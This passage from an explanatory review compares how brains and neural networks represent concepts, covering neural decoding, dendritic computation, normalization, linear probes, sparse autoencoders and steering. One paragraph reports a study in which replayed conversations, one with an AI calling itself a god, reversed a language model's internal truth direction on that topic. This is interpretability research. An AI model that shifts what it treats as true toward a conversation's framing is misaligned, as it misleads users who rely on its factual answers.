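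Most of the V4 sites came from one monkey and most of the IT sites from the other, so a difference between the animals could have looked like a difference between the areas. But the gap was even larger when Yang and colleagues used only the data from the monkey with the most V4 sites. The study is good evidence that these two concepts have more consistent directions in IT, though 60% and 66% are far from perfect, and four categories with eight objects each are too few to show whether most concepts follow the same pattern.

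*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* reports another score below 50%, from people who chased prey around a screen. A readout trained to tell whether the player was on the left or the right was 73% accurate when applied to the position of the prey the player chose to chase, but only 32% accurate for the unchosen prey. Reversing its answers for the unchosen prey would make it 68% accurate, so the neurons represented the positions of the player and the unchosen prey along related axes, with left and right swapped.

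### Concept cells

All these analyses test for a concept in the combined activity of many neurons. The rival view is that each concept has its own small group of neurons. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described such neurons, called concept cells, in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Each concept cell responds to a particular person or thing across very different stimuli.

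*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* tested whether neurons' responses to a person depend on context. The researchers recorded 737 units, some of which combined several neurons, in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. The patients learned and recalled four short stories that placed each of two people in two different settings. The setting did not alter the responses to a person.

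In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), hippocampal cells that were selective for a particular noun became active again when patients read a pronoun that referred to it. The pronoun looks nothing like the noun, so the cells can't have been responding only to the written word. This is evidence about how the hippocampus represents what a sentence refers to, but it doesn't show whether words with related meanings have related patterns of activity.

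The largest of these studies, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026), recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each patient saw a question, such as "Bigger?", followed by two pictures to compare. Firing depended on the picture in 597 neurons and on the question in 200, with only 73 neurons in both groups. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question. The count of picture neurons is inflated because the researchers had chosen pictures that already produced responses.

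A linear readout of the picture neurons was 99.5% accurate at identifying which of four pictures a patient was seeing, even when it had trained on different questions. A readout of the question neurons was 87% accurate at identifying which of five questions the patient had seen, and 76% accurate on new pictures. The researchers had selected the question neurons for responding to the question on average across pictures, which would favour generalization.

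Bausch and colleagues found combination effects in 1.6% of neurons, whereas Courellis reports that 26% responded only to combinations of task variables. These figures are less contradictory than they look because the studies used different statistical criteria and tasks. Bausch and colleagues required significance at 0.001, while Courellis used 0.05 and tested several combinations for each neuron, so many more neurons would have passed by chance. Courellis's patients also had to reverse their response to the same image when the context changed, which requires a nonlinear combination.

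Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) report in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* that some neurons in this region represented different things in a spatial task and a memory task. A neuron that responds to the same thing across settings within one task could therefore still respond to something else in another.

### Generalizing and separating

Concept cells are compatible with linear representation. If one neuron fires whenever a certain person appears and stays silent otherwise, its axis in activity space is a direction for that person, and it is the same in every context. Concept cells fit less well with linear representation of properties that several concepts share. Suppose that a brain has one dedicated cell each for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", and we list the cells' activity in that order. King minus queen is (1, −1, 0, 0) and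 man minus woman is (0, 0, 1, −1). These vectors are at right angles, so this code has no consistent direction for gender, even though each of the four concepts has its own direction.

The directions become more consistent if cells also respond to objects similar to the ones they prefer. Suppose each cell in the four-object example responds with a strength of 1 to its preferred object, r to an object that differs in either shape or colour, and r² to the object that differs in both. The abstraction score for shape is then 2r/(1 + r²), which is 0 for dedicated cells (r = 0) and 0.8 when r is 0.5. But the XOR signal, obtained by adding the activity of the two cells on one side of the problem and subtracting that of the other two, is only a quarter as large at r = 0.5 as it is with dedicated cells. Broader tuning therefore makes it easier to generalize about shape but harder to pick out arbitrary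 combinations.

Bernardi and colleagues found a compromise between the two. They simulated populations whose activity was a weighted sum of context, value and action, which places the conditions at the corners of a box. They adjusted the box to match the cross-condition generalization in the recordings and then measured ordinary decoding across all 35 splits. Decoding was more accurate from the real neurons than from any simulation. In the recordings, average accuracy was 70 to 75% before the image and 88 to 89% after it, depending on the brain area. These areas therefore mixed the variables nonlinearly while keeping some directions fairly consistent, as the four-object code does when k is between 0 and 1.

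It is harder to tell how far these directions would generalize outside the experiments. Bernardi and colleagues used only four images, and Courellis's patients saw four per session. The image models that Sonthalia and colleagues studied often had a consistent direction for a concept within one kind of picture but not across kinds, and the same could easily be true of a brain. Courellis and colleagues say in *The shape of our thoughts* that they want to use richer and more naturalistic tasks.

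Training may also create the directions that researchers later find. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed neurons while monkeys learned a task in which colours signalled the context. One set of stimuli used blue and green for the two contexts, and another used pink and khaki. Early in learning, a neuron's context preference in the first set did not predict its preference in the second (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained to identify the context from one set also worked on the other. The monkeys acquired the shared context direction during learning, so recordings from well-trained animals may not show how the same brain area represents concepts the animals have never had to use.

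The conditions tested in cross-condition generalization are also new only to the readout, and the animal may have seen them hundreds of times. To test the animal itself, Bernardi and colleagues suggest teaching a monkey a new cue for each context using three of the four images, then presenting the fourth image with each cue for the first time. If the monkey relies on a shared direction for context, it should probably link each new cue to the fourth image without further training.

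## Measurements of what single neurons compute

Successful decoding doesn't show that the brain itself computes weighted sums, because that depends on how single neurons combine their inputs. Neurons roughly add up their inputs and fire when the total is high enough, but the inputs also interact in ways that no weighted sum can reproduce.

### The textbook neuron

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical device that fires when enough of its inputs are active. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, gives each input an adjustable weight and fires when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold, like a linear readout with a yes-or-no output.

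The unit sums its inputs linearly, but its threshold makes the output nonlinear. Two inputs that are each too weak to make the unit fire may do so together. The boundary between inputs that make it fire and inputs that don't is still flat. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* explains that such units can compute AND, OR and NOT, but not XOR.

A more realistic version replaces the threshold with a curve, so the firing rate rises gradually with the weighted sum of the inputs. The unit still can't compute XOR, because it responds identically to any two input patterns with the same weighted sum. Researchers can therefore test the textbook model by keeping this sum fixed and changing how the inputs are arranged.

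### Branches that do more than add

Pyramidal neurons are the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex. They receive most of their excitatory inputs on their dendrites, the branching fibres that carry signals to the cell body, or soma. Inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can strengthen each other's effects, because many synapses use NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the surrounding membrane is already partly activated. If enough neighbouring synapses are active at once, they can set off a local spike in the dendrite.

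Polsky, Mel and Schiller (2004), in *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, stimulated pairs of sites on the dendrites of rat cortical neurons. Inputs to different branches, or far apart on one branch, added linearly. The combined effect of nearby inputs on the same branch followed an S-shaped curve, first shallow, then steep, then flat. Griesius, Richardson and Kullmann (2025), in *Supralinear dendritic integration in murine dendrite-targeting interneurons*, reported that the combined effect of inputs can also exceed the sum of their separate effects in a class of inhibitory mouse neurons.

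Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, had already found a simple formula for this kind of behaviour in a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus. In this formula, each of the cell's several dozen thin branches adds up its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. The soma then adds up the results and applies a threshold. The cell thus resembles a small neural network, with the branches as its hidden layer and the soma as its output unit.

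A neuron of this kind can solve the four-object problem from the first section. Suppose it has one input each for square, circle, red and blue, so that each object activates two inputs. The "square" and "red" inputs connect to one branch, and the "circle" and "blue" inputs to another. One active input on a branch raises the soma's voltage by 1 millivolt, but two on the same branch raise it by 4. A red square or a blue circle activates both inputs on one branch and produces 4 millivolts, while a blue square or a red circle activates one input on each branch and produces 2. A threshold of 3 millivolts therefore separates the two groups.

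In this account, the brain still matches patterns with weighted sums, but it computes many of those sums inside individual neurons. A single neuron might therefore detect a concept in a population's signals even when no linear readout can, so linear decoding could underestimate what the next stage of the brain can extract in one step.

### XOR in human dendrites

More excitation never reduces the two-branch neuron's output, so the neuron can't solve a harder version of XOR, in which it receives two excitatory inputs and must respond to either one alone but not to both. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports dendrites that might solve this version.

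Researchers studied slices of living cortex removed from 27 patients with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. They placed one electrode in a neuron's soma and another in its main dendrite, and injected current. Stronger currents usually make a neuron fire more, but these dendrites produced calcium-based spikes that were largest when the current just reached the threshold and shrank as it increased. On the curve the researchers fitted to data from 12 dendrites, a current twice the threshold would produce a spike about 8% of the maximum size.

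Increasing the current in a dendrite sometimes reduced or stopped the soma's firing. In one neuron, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the soma fire, but weaker and stronger ones did not. The soma's firing decreased with stronger dendritic current in four of the 12 cells whose dendrites fired repeatedly and could trigger the soma. In 20 of 37 cells, however, the dendritic spikes never made the soma fire.

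The XOR result comes from a simulation in which Gidon and colleagues gave a model neuron the response curve they had measured and connected two groups of 25 synapses to its dendrite. Either group alone triggered a large dendritic spike, while both together produced a much smaller one. In their scheme, the soma computes OR because it fires for either group or both, and the XOR signal stays in the dendrite. The four cells that fired less as current increased suggest that a similar signal could reach the output, but the researchers did not test this by activating two groups of real synapses.

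*Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* reports another simulation, in which the dendrite's response rose and then fell only when the model included calcium channels. Without them, the response rose with the number of active synapses and levelled off. *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation* reports that human neurons from the same layers can produce NMDA spikes, but less readily than rodent neurons, so human dendrites are not more nonlinear in every respect. Matthew Larkum, one of Gidon's co-authors, said in a news item from ECN Berlin that researchers still lacked information about how these dendrites operate "when the whole brain is active".

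### A deep network for one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network must be to imitate it (*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, preprint 2020, journal article 2021). They used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. They activated its synapses at random and trained networks to predict the soma's voltage and whether the cell would fire at each millisecond.

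The first test of the method used an integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simple model that adds up weighted inputs, lets their effects fade over time, and resets after each spike. The table shows the networks that gave a good match. The spike score is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Simulated neuron | Matching network | Spike score | Variation in voltage explained |
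| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrate-and-fire | One hidden unit | 0.997 | Not given |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 | 95.0% |
| Complete layer 5 neuron | Seven hidden layers with 128 channels each | 0.991 | 94.6% |

One unit was enough to model the neuron that only adds its inputs, even though those inputs arrive at different times. The layer 5 neuron required more than one unit, even without NMDA receptors. Restoring the receptors raised the required depth from one hidden layer to seven, so most of the extra depth came from interactions between synapses.

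Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that seven layers is an upper limit, because training may have missed a smaller network that would work. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their accuracy was already close to its best with four layers. The depth needed also depends on how precise the prediction has to be. *Dendrites and Efficiency* points out that earlier studies predicted a neuron's average firing rate, which is easier than predicting individual spikes. Two layers could therefore be enough to predict firing rates but too few to predict spikes.

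The neuron also cannot learn everything that a seven-layer network can. In Beniaguev and colleagues' account, learning changes only the neuron's synaptic weights, which correspond to the network's first layer, while the later layers stay fixed. The random inputs are a more serious limitation, because they may bring out interactions that are rare in a working brain or miss others that are common. The researchers' institute, ELSC, leaves the question of which of these abilities the brain uses to future work.

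### Divisive normalization

Neurons also affect each other's responses. In divisive normalization, a neuron's response is its own input divided by a total that includes the activity of its neighbours. Neuroscientists first proposed this to explain recordings from the primary visual cortex of cats. A common version, which *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* sets out, is

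Rᵢ = γDᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + D₁ⁿ + D₂ⁿ + …),

where Rᵢ is the response of neuron i and Dᵢ is a weighted sum of its inputs, called its drive. The constant γ sets the maximum response, σ sets how much drive a neuron needs before its response levels off, and n is often about 2 in primary visual cortex.

Suppose there are only two neurons, with γ = 100 spikes per second, σ = 10 and n = 2. Stimulus A gives the first neuron a drive of 20 and the second a drive of 0. Stimulus B gives them drives of 5 and 20. When both stimuli appear, the drives add up to 25 and 20. The first neuron's responses are then:

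| Stimulus | Calculation | Spikes per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 × 20² / (10² + 20² + 0²) | 80 |
| B | 100 × 5² / (10² + 5² + 20²) | 5 |
| A and B | 100 × 25² / (10² + 25² + 20²) | 56 |

If responses were additive, the last figure would be 85. B excites the neuron when it appears alone but reduces its response to A. A weighted sum can't reproduce this, even if a threshold or an increasing function is applied to the sum, because B's weight would have to be both positive and negative.

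Real responses show similar departures from addition. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* cites evidence that the response to several stimuli together in human visual cortex is smaller than the sum of the responses to each alone. Several studies in monkeys have found that a weighted average of the separate responses fits better than a sum. For example, if two objects separately produce 40 and 20 spikes per second, an equally weighted average gives 30 for the pair rather than the sum, 60.

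However, if n = 1 and every neuron has the same divisor, normalization changes the length of the population's activation vector but not its direction. A linear readout that depends only on whether a weighted sum is above zero then gives the same answer before and after the division. Different divisors would change the vector's direction, and Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, report that normalization strength varies greatly between neurons in higher visual areas. Even then, a concept may remain linearly readable, as face identity was in DiCarlo and Cox's simulation of nonlinear neurons.

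### How neurons behave in a living brain

A nonlinear neuron can be almost linear in practice if its usual inputs cover only a small part of its range. For example, suppose a neuron normalizes only by its own drive, with n = 1, σ = 100 and γ = 100. Two inputs that each provide a drive of 5 produce responses of 4.8 separately and 9.1 together, 5% less than the sum of the separate responses. With drives of 100, the responses are 50 separately and 67 together, a third less than their sum. Dendrites could also be nearly linear if the synapses active at any moment are scattered over many branches, because inputs to separate branches mostly add, as Polsky and colleagues found.

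Neurons in primary visual cortex don't seem to stay in their linear range when animals look at natural images. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* tested several models of how these neurons respond to such images in macaques. A model with divisive normalization predicted their responses better than one that, like the textbook neuron, applied a fixed curve to a weighted sum. But signals pass through several stages between the eye and these neurons, so some of the nonlinearity could arise in those earlier stages.

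In *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026) used a fluorescent protein to track voltage in living mice at dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions where most excitatory synapses sit. An electrode recorded from the soma at the same time. When the soma was at rest, spine events averaged an estimated 23 millivolts, but only 0.6 millivolts reached the soma. A standard model of passive dendrites predicted 2.7 millivolts at the soma. When the soma was already active, spine events were about the same size, but the soma's voltage rose by an average of 15 millivolts.

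Cornejo and colleagues conclude that dendrites favour inputs that arrive together. This is compatible with a weighted sum in which each synapse has a small weight. A neuron of this type receives roughly 8,000 excitatory inputs, and about 26 simultaneous inputs of 0.6 millivolts each would add up to 15 millivolts. To detect an interaction between inputs, researchers would have to activate two known groups of synapses separately and then together, and compare the soma's responses. The mice were also under anaesthesia, which can change both the inputs a neuron receives and how it combines them.

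Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, studied awake mice that had learned to lick in a direction indicated by a cue. They imaged synaptic input and calcium signals in the uppermost dendrites of layer 5 neurons. Dendritic spikes came with a rise in synaptic activity that lasted hundreds of milliseconds and was highly specific to the dendrite that produced the spike. This suggests that in a behaving animal, at least some dendrites receive concentrated input rather than input scattered evenly over the cell, and such input can make a neuron's response differ from a weighted sum of its inputs.

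## Probing deep networks with linear classifiers

Researchers can record only a small sample of a brain's neurons, but they can save the activity of every unit in an artificial network. They often train a linear probe to recover a concept from that activity, and many of these probes succeed. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. It is harder to work out why a probe succeeds, and whether it will still work on different inputs or after the network changes.

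### How a linear probe works

Researchers train a linear probe the same way as a neural decoder, with one layer's activation vectors in place of firing rates. They run the network on labelled inputs, such as sentences marked true or false, and record the vectors. They then fit the probe to some of the vectors, without changing the network, and test it on the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows at which layer the concept becomes easy to decode.

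A concept with several possible values, such as a part of speech, needs one weighted sum per value. If h is the activation vector, the probe computes the scores z = Wh + b and gives value i the probability

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

The most probable value is the one with the highest score, so the boundary between any two values is still flat.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error in naming the object in a new picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the pixels to 31% near the output. A later layer can't contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, so the improvement must come from a change in the information's format, like the untangling that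 DiCarlo and Cox described in visual cortex. Training directly rewards linear separability only at the end of the network, where the last step is a linear classifier.

Probes can also do well on an untrained network. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were random. Random nonlinear mixing adds dimensions, as it does in populations of neurons. Researchers therefore often run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

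### Pieces on an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. The training data included only the square each player chose, without the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

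The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, but probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with the labels "mine" and "yours" from the first section. The model has eight layers, not seven as Lee and colleagues state. The table shows the probes' accuracy.

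| Probe | First layer probed | Best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

About 53% of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76%. An accuracy of 75% is no better than this, so the linear probes seem to have recovered very little about colour.

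Both teams were right about the labels they tested. A nonlinear probe can recover colour because it can multiply ownership by turn. Ownership is also more useful for the task the model was trained on, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, whatever their colour. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found nearly the same accuracy for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5% depending on the layer.

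A probe's accuracy depends on the choice of positions as well as labels. If a researcher tested only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would mean the same thing, and a linear probe for black would succeed. On white's turns, the same probe should get nearly every disc's colour wrong, because the direction for black reverses with each turn.

Nanda and colleagues warn against assuming that a network uses the concepts that seem natural to people. In Newton's law, the force of gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a unit's activity equals that square, a researcher could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that one set of labels can't be read linearly from one layer. But if researchers can keep changing the labels until a probe works, no result could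 count against linear representation. New labels are more convincing if they also predict something the researcher didn't use to choose them. The Othello labels passed such a test, because Nanda and colleagues could change the model's moves by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising the usual label for each word. If an activation vector reveals which word the network is reading, the probe can learn that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the network does not represent parts of speech.

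Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. These tags follow no pattern, so the probe has to learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for the first layer of the language model ELMo.

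| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with the large hidden layer scored only 0.1 percentage points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but more than 21 points higher on the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe this flexible could have learned much of the task itself. This is the main reason for using linear probes. A linear probe also does roughly what a single unit in the next layer could do, whereas a nonlinear probe may add a step that the network never takes, such as multiplying ownership by turn.

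Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its own probing method scored 74% on random tags, although other tests in the study suggested that it learned less by itself than standard probes do. A random tag depends only on the word, and a language model's activations may make the word very easy to identify, so high accuracy on random tags can partly reflect the activations.

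### Probes that read something else

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes the property being probed. But a probe can also predict the real labels better than random ones by detecting something that tends to accompany the property.

This problem is clear in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), which examines whether a single direction separates reasoning from factual recall. Nabi trained probes on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to distinguish maths problems from trivia questions. In his first dataset, prompt length alone identified the question type with about 96.5% accuracy. He then built a set of 400 questions with similar lengths, which reduced that accuracy to 65%. The probe was 99.75% accurate on the new set, but a classifier that used only word frequencies still reached 96%.

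When Nabi shuffled the labels, the probe's accuracy on new questions fell to 49%, so memorising did not explain its success with the original labels. But this control can't show whether the probe detected reasoning or mathematical vocabulary. Nabi claims only that the direction separates these two groups of questions.

Researchers can design a control for a particular confound they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether transplanting an activation vector from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on them. They scored every probe by its AUROC, the probability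 that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they must have used information beyond position.

### Common facts and rare facts

Linear readouts also seem to work better for facts that appear often in a network's training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital, in three language models with public training data.

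They used a linear map instead of a classifier. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation vector for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and o the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The approximation is

o ≈ Ws + b.

To compute W, the researchers measured how small changes in s affect o for eight examples of the relation, averaged the results, and rescaled the average. They did not fit W to labels. If everything between s and o were linear, changes in s would have the same effect on o for every musician, and one map would work for all of them.

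The researchers tested each map by using it to edit a subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet". In the OLMo models, the success rate correlated 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training text. It correlated less with how often the subject appeared at all (0.66) or how often the answer did (0.59). Edits succeeded over 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this was true both early and late in training.

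Models can also recall facts accurately when the linear map works badly. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues don't know how the model recalls these facts. It may use a nonlinear method, or a linear one that a single map for the whole relation does not capture.

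The study can't show that frequency causes linear structure, because frequent relations may also be simpler, and the model recalls them more accurately. An experiment that changed how often pairs appear in the training text could settle this. Still, the connection is useful for prediction. The researchers fitted a statistical model to OLMo's maps and used it to estimate how often particular answers appeared in GPT-J's training data. The estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based on the language model's confidence and accuracy. If frequency matters, studies that probe only well-known facts will overstate how often linear maps work.

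### Searching for directions without labels

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a small network that takes another network's activation vector a, computes a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, called latents, and uses them to build a reconstruction:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

No latent is negative, and each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. In the standard version, training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the latents, to minimise

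|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, favours using only a few latents for each input. Some newer versions limit the number of active latents directly.

The second term influences which directions the autoencoder learns. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, reconstructing the vector (4, 3) requires latents of 4 and 3, for a penalty of 7λ. Adding the direction (0.8, 0.6) allows a single latent of 5 to reconstruct it, which reduces the penalty to 5λ. Training will therefore tend to add this direction if such vectors are common. This makes the method suitable for superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. But (4, 3) might also be the sum of two separate concepts that often occur together, such as "red" and "square". Giving red squares their own direction would still reduce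 the penalty by 2λ, even if the network has no separate concept of a red square.

Many latents look meaningful. According to Lee and colleagues, one in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. But the method assumes that activations are sums of directions, so it would produce a list of directions even for a network that did not work this way.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reasoned that if a sparse autoencoder's latents correspond to real concepts, they should help probes when data are scarce or unreliable. They tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, using the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a linear probe on up to 128 latents whose values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods using the model's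 original activations, including ordinary linear probes.

For most of the tests, they picked the best method for each task on one set of data and scored it on another, so that autoencoder probes would not get credit for winning by chance. With plenty of training data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including autoencoder probes among the options slightly lowered the average score. Including them did not improve the average score when there were few examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison on partly mislabelled data, autoencoder probes did no better than ordinary linear probes.

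This is good evidence that current autoencoders add little to ordinary probes for classification. It is weaker evidence about whether the autoencoders' directions are real, because an ordinary probe can fit its direction to the task's labels, while an autoencoder learns its directions without them.

### Whether a direction lasts

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on eight datasets that differed from the training data. For example, they changed the language of the text or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Autoencoder probes often performed worse than ordinary linear probes. In one task, which was to detect the phrase "living room", one of the probe's eight latents responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. When they kept only the most relevant latent, the probe's AUROC on the altered data rose by 0.024.

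Further training can change a concept's direction even when the concept remains easy to read. Nabi compared the original Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that had undergone reinforcement learning on maths problems. Probes trained separately for each version separated maths from trivia with an AUROC of 1.00. Nabi also measured the direction in each version as the difference between the two class averages. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged only 0.45 across the 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.17.

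A cosine of 0.45 is far from 1, but two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the new direction still overlapped substantially with the old one. The old direction may also have remained useful. Under the formula that Yang and colleagues derived for brain recordings, a readout that is 99.5% accurate along the new direction would be about 88% accurate along the old one at a cosine of 0.45, and 67% accurate at 0.17. These estimates assume that noise is equal in all directions and that the threshold is reset for the new model. Nabi's result therefore casts doubt on methods that assume a direction stays fixed during training, but it doesn't show that an old probe would stop working. It also comes from one small model, and Nabi did not carry out the extra training himself.

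A conversation can reverse a probe's classifications without any change to the network's weights. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions, pairing each question once with "yes" and once with "no". They trained a linear probe to classify each answer as factually correct or incorrect from the model's activations at that answer. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, so a negative difference meant that the probe scored the wrong answer higher.

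The probe worked well on new questions, but the total became negative when Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe may have detected which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to find a direction that worked for both.

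They then replayed existing conversations to the model, including one about AI consciousness and one in which an AI talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe's outputs for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but its outputs for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. This happened even when the model had not written the conversation, though a story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

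These reversals differ from the rotation that Nabi measured. The direction still separated right from wrong answers to general questions, while answers about the topic under discussion moved to the other side of the boundary. The model may have changed what it treats as true, or the direction may represent what is true for the character the model is playing. Either way, a probe that has passed every test on isolated questions may misclassify answers about that topic.

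### Probes compared with neural decoders

Probes and neural decoders use the same mathematics, but researchers have much better data for probes. Majaj and colleagues had only 168 recording sites in IT and had to average responses over many presentations of each image to reduce noise. Nanda and colleagues could use all 512 activations in each layer of the Othello model and trained their probes on 3.5 million games. They had no noise to average out, because a network normally produces the same activations each time it is given the same input.

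The lack of noise can also make a network's concepts look more prominent than they are. In the four-object example, which includes noise, XOR can be read out with only 69% accuracy when the nonlinear mixing is weak (k = 0.5). Without noise, even the slightest mixing raises this to 100%. Other variation in the input can obscure such a weak signal in a real network, but a probe with millions of examples may still find it. High accuracy is therefore easier to achieve in a network than in a brain, and is often weaker evidence that the concept strongly affects the activity.

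A linear probe can show that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions that part of a model must meet to represent a concept: it must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must change the concept's role in the model's predictions. A probe tests only the first condition.

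A network can also use information for some decisions and not others. In the second half of an Othello game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use a shortcut, because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But altering the board directions changed its predictions even in these positions, so it was still using the board to some extent.

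## Experiments that alter activity in networks and in brains

A probe can read a concept from a direction that the network never uses. Suppose two units in a layer both have an activity of +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, but the next layer gives the second unit a weight of zero. A probe trained on either unit would identify every shape, so probing can't show which unit the network uses. Reversing each unit's activity in turn would show this, because reversing the first would make the network treat squares as circles, while reversing the second would leave the output unchanged.

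Lee and colleagues call what a probe tests the formation of a representation, and what an intervention tests its use.

### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest intervention in a network is steering, which replaces an activation vector h with

h + a·v,

where v is the steering vector and a sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation vector for inputs with the concept minus the average for inputs without it. If a unit in the next layer has weights u, its total changes by a(u·v). Steering therefore affects every unit whose weights are not at right angles to v, including units that have nothing to do with the concept.

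Steering can also produce activity that no real input would. In the three-unit code from the first section, which carries s, c and s·c, the step from circle to square is (2, 0, 2) for red objects and (2, 0, −2) for blue ones. The average step is (2, 0, 0). Adding it to the activity for a red circle, (−1, 1, −1), gives (1, 1, −1). The first two units now match a red square, but the third has the wrong sign, so later layers may respond unpredictably.

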